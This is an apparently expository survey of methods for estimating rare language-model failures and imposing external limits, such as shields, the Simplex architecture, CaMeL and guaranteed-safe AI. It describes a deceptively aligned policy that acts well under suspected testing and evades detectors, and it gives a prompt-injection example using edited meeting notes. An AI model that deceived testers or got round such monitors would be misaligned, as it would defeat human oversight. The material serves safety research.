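A test normally records only whether the policy failed. But a language model samples its tokens, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures these probabilities and uses the largest ones to forecast how high they would get in a much bigger set of queries.

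Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the rule that Jones and colleagues fit, it shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful reply about 1.7% of the time, although the testers may never have seen a harmful reply.

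They tried this on queries asking Claude models from 2024 how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model, rather than the probability of any harmful reply.

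The forecasts come from a line fitted to the ten highest values in the test set, and their error has no proved limit. If one query in a million always works for a reason that the other queries don't share, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

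### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano leads, wants to estimate failure rates far too small for sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from a policy M, a distribution D of inputs and a catastrophe detector C, a program that returns 1 if an output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the tail probability

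P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

The center counts an outcome as catastrophic only if it must never happen. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every such outcome, and it must be possible to build a useful policy that almost never triggers it. Nobody knows how to build such a detector for a powerful system, which is the specification problem again. The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as the detector and give it more time than the policy had. This model could question the policy about each part of a proposed action, run experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand.

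### Importance sampling

One way to estimate a small probability is to make the failure common and then correct for having done so. Suppose a policy fails only when three particular tokens appear in three particular places, and each has an independent probability of 1/100. The failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If a program draws inputs from a new distribution in which each of these tokens has probability 1/2, one sample in eight fails. It counts each failure with weight

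(0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶

which is the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, the right answer. With 1,000 samples the typical error is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140 million samples to do as well.

But if the policy also fails on a separate group of inputs with a total probability of 10⁻⁵, and the new distribution almost never produces them, the program will nearly always report 10⁻⁶. That is one-eleventh of the true failure probability, and the samples will not reveal the error. An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but only because a few of them draw one of these inputs and give it an enormous weight.

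The same method works for the randomness in a language model's replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and adjust a copy of the model's weights until the rare event becomes common in its output, then sample from the copy and reweight. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For the main type of event, a given token appearing anywhere in the reply, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below 10⁻⁷. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16, using 128 samples each after training.

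Yang and colleagues chose such artificial events because they could check the answers. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 100 billion replies. They warn that the usual diagnostic for unstable weights can show no problem even when the method misses an entire way of failing. Since the prompt is fixed, the result doesn't limit what an adversary could achieve with another prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by repeatedly moving the sampling budget to partial replies that seem to be heading towards the failure.

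### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of failure only if it finds failures, which can be impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that maps any input to 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

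Activation extrapolation applies this idea to networks by fitting a probability distribution to a network's activations on ordinary inputs, then calculating how often that distribution would produce the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the last layer's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any run, so n runs give n² combinations. If a failure requires unusual values in both parts, and each occurs once in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 10⁻⁸, even if no single run contained both.

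Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so the estimate can be wrong. If the two unusual values always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times the estimate, and if they never do, it is zero.

Wu and Hilton compared two methods of each kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as Python code tokens or Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. A "failure" occurred when the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happened with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once under ordinary sampling. They estimated the reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples. The rarest failures occurred only about four times in those samples,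 so their reference probabilities are rough.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | Makes each token more likely if it raises the target's score | Best on the smaller models |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Changes one token at a time, keeping track of the whole input | Best on the larger models |
| Extrapolation, two independent parts | Recombines parts of the last layer's values | Third |
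| Extrapolation, bell curve | Fits a Gaussian to the target's shortfall in score | Barely better than a constant guess |

Importance sampling beat extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that nobody would have known probabilities for a real catastrophe. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, whereas the better extrapolation method tends to overestimate their probabilities.

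Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. It keeps a population of activation lists, discards those furthest from the failure, then copies and slightly changes the rest. If one in ten survives each round and it takes nine rounds to reach the failure, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When the scoring treated high and low errors about equally, this method did better than the better extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the scoring penalized low estimates heavily, the extrapolation method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates may be preferable for catastrophic risks, but a tendency to overestimate does not prove an upper limit.

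### Training against the estimate

If the estimate changes smoothly with the policy's weights, developers can train the policy to lower it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a contest in which an adversary picks the distribution and training adjusts the weights θ:

min over θ of max over D of P(C(M_θ(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Training against an adversary that chooses input distributions is the same as adversarial training if each distribution must always return the same input. A broader distribution lets the adversary include failures that it suspects but cannot find. This adds little when the failure probability is estimated by importance sampling, because the gradient still comes from failing inputs that the sampler has found. Training on an estimate based on activations can change the policy even when no failing input has been found.

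In one of the center's examples, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. A program can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and, assuming the conditions are independent, multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Training could then make each condition rarer, even though nobody has seen all three at once. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Training might also lower the estimate by making the independence assumption less accurate, while leaving the policy just as dangerous. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate even when training optimizes against its estimates.

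### Modelling every layer

Extrapolation from the last layer still starts with sampled runs. A program can avoid samples altogether by following the whole distribution through the network, much as interval propagation follows a box. The simplest version uses Gaussians and treats the policy and the detector as one network:

1. Describe the inputs by their means and covariances (a covariance measures how two values vary together).
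2. Calculate the means and covariances after the next layer, and treat its values as Gaussian too.
3. Repeat to the end and read off the probability that the detector returns 1.

The second step introduces errors, and they can be largest in the tail. Suppose a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 enters a ReLU. The output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. It exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate is about 90,000 times too low after one unit, because the Gaussian fits typical values much better than rare ones.

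The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for two other reasons. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed a value. Suppose one layer takes x and passes on both x and h(x), where h is a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 about equally often. The next layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of returning 1 is 1. But a simple description of the first layer's output cannot represent how h(x) depends on x, so the method treats the two results as independent and estimates the probability as 0.5.

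The other problem is how to treat activations that no input can produce. If the description includes them, a network that checks its own values for consistency will seem to fail the check sometimes, though it never does. If the description leaves them out, every estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of real inputs, which is too restrictive. Suppose a policy is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one among N, and nobody can quickly tell which. A reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), but this can be an exact failure rate only if a failing input exists. Verifiers also include impossible activations, but their bounds stay valid and only become looser, whereas a probability estimate can become too low.

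### Random networks

In 2026 the center showed that an improved version of the approach can beat sampling on one class of networks, fully connected ones with random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The method tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Later terms describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for example by being lopsided.

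They proved that, for a fixed number of layers of width n and a small enough target error, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same average error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

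For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The method beat every alternative tested down to probabilities of nearly 10⁻⁸. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

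Trained policies are much harder. In a random network the later cumulants are small enough to drop, but training can make particular ones important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and the step to trained networks is still missing. The random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights, but for a trained network with only 432, *AlgZoo*, also from the Center, says that even matching sampling without using samples would be a major breakthrough.

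The Alignment Research Center hopes to close the gap by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), watching training may be necessary, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone with only the finished weights might then be unable to make a good estimate. The method also needs a description of realistic inputs, which is much harder to write for conversations than for Gaussian noise. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

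### Would a deceptive policy have a higher tail probability?

The center wants to estimate such small probabilities mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a policy with harmful goals behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Adversarial training may never catch such a policy. But the center argues that even a very careful one will occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on its goals. A benign policy should almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. If the deceptive policy makes this mistake once in a trillion tests and the benign one acts catastrophically with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, an estimator could tell them apart even if it were wrong by a factor of a billion.

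This argument depends heavily on the detector. A detector that catches only a few catastrophes is enough, because the deceptive policy's tail probability will still be much higher. But if the policy can find a catastrophic action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that one and keep its measured probability at zero. False alarms raise the measured probability instead. If harmless outputs trigger the detector once in a billion inputs, they will hide a catastrophic output that occurs once in a trillion.

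Estimating the probability of failure also requires the policy to fail on inputs that D contains. The policy might fail only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of the 2,048-bit number in the earlier example. A distribution over every possible text would include those factors, but with a probability so small that the policy would look almost as safe as a benign one. The center accepts that its present methods would miss such cases. It hopes that an estimator could eventually use any information the policy contains about its future inputs, but extracting that information is also an unsolved problem.

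Accurate estimation is also NP-hard in general. Suppose a policy behaves catastrophically whenever its input solves a certain 3-SAT formula with 200 clauses. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². This estimate is reasonable for a formula chosen at random, but it could be far too low if training selected one with many solutions. The Alignment Research Center replies that training must have used some information to select that formula, and that an estimator with the same information could correct its estimate, but the center has no general method for doing this. The claim about deceptive policies therefore rests on a plausible argument, and it could fail because of either the detector or the choice of D.

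### Estimates and proofs

Even an extremely small estimate of the failure probability is not a worst-case bound. If D gives N inputs equal probability, a single failing input has probability 1/N, so a proof that the failure probability is below 1/N would rule out every failure. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so such a proof would need a bound below about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. An unproved estimate of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ would not rule out a failing text, because the estimate could be wrong.

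The kinds of evidence also differ in what they cover. The 3/n limit is a theorem about random tests from a fixed distribution, with a stated chance of error. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the average error over random networks, so their method may be badly wrong on a particular network, especially if someone chose its weights to defeat the method. A sound certificate covers the actual network and every input in S.

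Estimates can still be useful where a proof is impossible. If a language model samples its tokens, the claim that it never produces a harmful reply is usually false, but it might be true that it does so less than once in a trillion replies. Proving that a detector never returns 1 would also require removing every input that causes a false alarm, whereas an estimate can still be useful if a few remain. A developer could use even a rough estimate to compare two versions of a policy or decide where to search for failures. To use it as a safety limit, the developer would need a proved bound on its error, and no method yet provides one for rare failures of large trained policies without drawing enough samples to see them.

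## Can limits be imposed from outside the network?

A separate program can limit a policy's outputs whatever the policy has learned. The simplest such program, called clipping, replaces the network's output f(x) with

y = min(b, max(a, f(x)))

Clipping the network's output f(x) gives a value y that equals f(x) if f(x) lies between a and b, and the nearer limit otherwise. The bound a ≤ y ≤ b therefore holds for every input and every network. However, floating-point arithmetic represents results such as 0/0 with a special value, "not a number", which some clipping functions pass through unchanged. The program has to replace it with a safe default.

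Clipping limits each output separately, so a sequence of permitted outputs can still be harmful. A medical pump that may deliver at most 2 units of a drug per hour can deliver 48 in a day, which could be fatal if the safe daily limit is 20. A program can prevent this by keeping a running total and stopping at 20. But an adversary could then make the policy use up the allowance in the first ten hours, leaving the patient without the drug for the other 14. A pump that never delivers anything also stays within both limits, so they don't guarantee that the patient gets enough of the drug.

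### Shields

The safe range often depends on the situation, and an action that is harmless now may make an accident unavoidable later. A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to block such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds.

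A program builds the shield before the policy runs:

1. It starts with every state that meets the specification.
2. It removes each state in which no action is certain to lead to another remaining state.
3. It repeats step 2 until no more states drop out.

If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve is locked open for one more second, the level could reach 100, so the program removes this state. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, because that could lead to the 98-litre state. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to the 96-litre state, so the shield blocks that action. It allows the valve to open at 93 litres, because the level can then reach at most 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since the level could fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again.

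The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen. Either way, no policy can violate the specification if the shield's model of the environment includes everything the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could have turned that action into a violation.

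Safety now depends on the shield's inputs instead of the policy's. If an adversary can lower the reading of the water level by 2 litres, a tank with 94 litres seems to hold 92 and the shield lets the valve open. A shield that allows for this error has to stop the valve from opening when the reading is above 91, which wastes some of the tank's capacity when nobody interferes.

In the experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues computed each shield in about two seconds or less. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while a car trained by the same method without one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the average score. However, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas the policy received only the screen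 image. For a real vehicle that relies on cameras, a shield would need another trustworthy way to measure the state.

Shields can also reduce performance. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, the learner settled on a longer route than necessary if it proposed only one action at a time or received a penalty for each correction. It found the best route when it could rank three actions and received no penalties. Without penalties, however, the shield must stay on after training, because the policy never had to learn to avoid unsafe actions.

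A strict shield is useless if every action carries some tiny risk, because it would have to block them all. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore concerns shields that limit the probability of a violation. These shields must limit the risk over the whole episode, not only at each step. For cases where the model is unknown, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from models learned from data. The guarantee can then be no better than the learned model.

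### Projection and fallback controllers

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor force, a program can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is called projection. If A(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, the program finds

the a in A(s) that minimises ‖a − f(x)‖

Clipping is the special case where A(s) is the same interval in every state. Suppose the next state is s + a plus a disturbance of up to 0.05, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. At s = 0.8, the largest safe action is 0.15. If the policy outputs 0.5, the program returns 0.15 instead, and the state cannot pass 1.

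The guarantee requires A(s) to contain only actions after which a safe action will still exist. Niklas Kochdumper and colleagues compute such sets with reachability analysis, using polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. A simpler method, published by Gal Dalal and colleagues in 2018, learns a linear model of how actions affect the constraints, so a formula gives the nearest allowed action. They reported no violations in their simulated tasks, but because the model is learned, this does not prove that violations are impossible. Projection can also return a poor action. If a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the safe set has two separate parts, and the nearest action may send the robot the long way round.

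Another option is to keep a simple controller in reserve and prove that it is safe from every state in some region, for instance with a barrier function. A monitor lets the learned policy act as long as its next action is certain to keep the system in that region, and otherwise switches to the reserve controller. Lui Sha described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in 2001. The learned policy can be any size because it does not have to be verified.

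For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the reserve controller could simply brake. Let v be the car's speed, t the time between decisions, p the greatest acceleration the policy can command and q the braking deceleration. The policy may keep control only if the gap is larger than

vt + ½pt² + (v + pt)²/(2q)

The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next decision, and the last is its braking distance after that. At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.1, p = 3 and q = 6, the gap must be at least 36.4 metres. If a wet road halves q, the gap must be at least 70.7 metres, and a monitor that still uses the dry-road figure gives no guarantee.

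This limit also makes the car brake when the policy could have steered safely around the obstacle. An adversary who can make the policy propose dangerous actions can therefore force the car to stop repeatedly, and it might never reach its destination. The car would still never hit a stationary obstacle, but stopping in fast traffic is safe only if the model includes the cars behind.

### Filters and restricted agents

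A filter that blocks harmful text resembles a shield, but no program can compute its safe set because nobody has a formula for harm. Developers therefore normally use a learned classifier, which an adversary can attack like any other learned policy. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

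Software can be designed to limit what any untrusted text can do, so that it doesn't have to recognise harmful text. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a private file to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes that an attacker has edited. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the user's instructions from everything else, including the text of the notes.

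1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: read the notes, find Bob's address, send the file there.
2. Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the notes and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a list of policies. One policy might forbid sending private files to an address from an untrusted document unless the user agrees.

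The attacker cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never saw the notes. The attacker can still get the other model to return a false address, but the policy in step 4 blocks the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox, which only controls which tools an agent may use, would let this email through if it permits email.

CaMeL enforces its restrictions with an ordinary program, so they hold however badly the language models behave on the attacker's text. The guarantee assumes that the labels and policies are right, that the interpreter has no exploitable bugs and that the user's request is honest. It does not ensure that the agent's reports are true, so an attacker can still make the agent return a false summary. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the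 defence.

CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of the remaining features, such as errors that change which step runs next, make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. This would make the interpreter easier to verify, but someone would still have to write the security policies.

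### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for much more capable systems. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what an output would do to the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

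One proposed example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk of harm. The laboratory makes a sequence only if the verifier can prove the risk is below the limit. The AI system that proposes or assesses sequences can remain a black box because the proof concerns its output.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees, and adversarial testing ranks below them.

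The proposal also includes a monitor, which checks the world model's predictions against what happens, and a backup system that takes over if the two differ. Developers can make the proofs easier by approving the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. The time limit also leaves fewer steps at which the world model can be wrong.

### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

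Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic model of the physical world that is accurate enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. By one estimate Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from sources other than software.

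Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it as a starting point. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic similarly objects that such models are far beyond current science.

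Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete or precise. It can represent uncertainty explicitly, and it can describe people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must cover. This avoids having to predict exactly what each person will do, but like a loose relaxation, it can make the guarantee too conservative. If a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, they could be anywhere within 10 metres after five seconds, and a car that must allow for this might never be able to drive down a busy street.

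They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every harmful effect of every output it approves. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a network's weights, where nobody can check it. They reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This supports using the method to organise evidence, though they also concede that the proof is only about the model.

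The other main criticism is that nobody can specify harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not help spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and the chatbot's makers cannot know where a reply will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult and warn that a simple substitute for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. They suggest using several specifications at once, or conditions that are stricter than necessary. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system also helps. Nobody has a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise in a model of the street.

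A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson had attacked the most ambitious version of the idea. The proposal also includes narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. These goals are realistic because they don't require simulating a body, which is what makes the broad goal so hard. A program can check each order against a list of sequences, but an adversary could then order a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

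### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple that lasts until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as power networks under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

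In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. The programme moved the money into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

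ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, although earlier projects continue, including one on medical supply chains. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including programs that contain AI agents and code that runs on Android devices. ARIA is also inviting further proposals. Teams will work on these in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy and transport as the tools improve, but for now the programme mostly verifies ordinary software instead of limiting what a general AI system does in the world.

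### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification used to take so much skilled labour that few organisations could afford it. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. But expert attackers failed to break the verified flight-control software that an American military programme built for drones and a helicopter in the 2010s.

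AI has greatly weakened the objection about labour. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In early 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The new version includes a computer-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

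These successes all started from an exact statement of what to prove. Even the statement about zlib doesn't require compression, so a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. AI can suggest specifications and look for cases where they fail, but people still have to decide what they want. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme funds tools that help people inspect them.

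Making proofs easier to produce also helps more with some programs than with others. A shield, a monitor or CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code that someone can design to be easy to verify. A large trained network is not, and verifying it remains NP-complete however good the prover is. Max Tegmark suggests in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that developers could sometimes replace the network with ordinary code. His group's software extracted an addition algorithm from a small trained network and rewrote it in Python, and the group then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. This works if what the network has learned fits in a short program and has a specification as clear as that of addition. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software too, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because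 developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built general systems.
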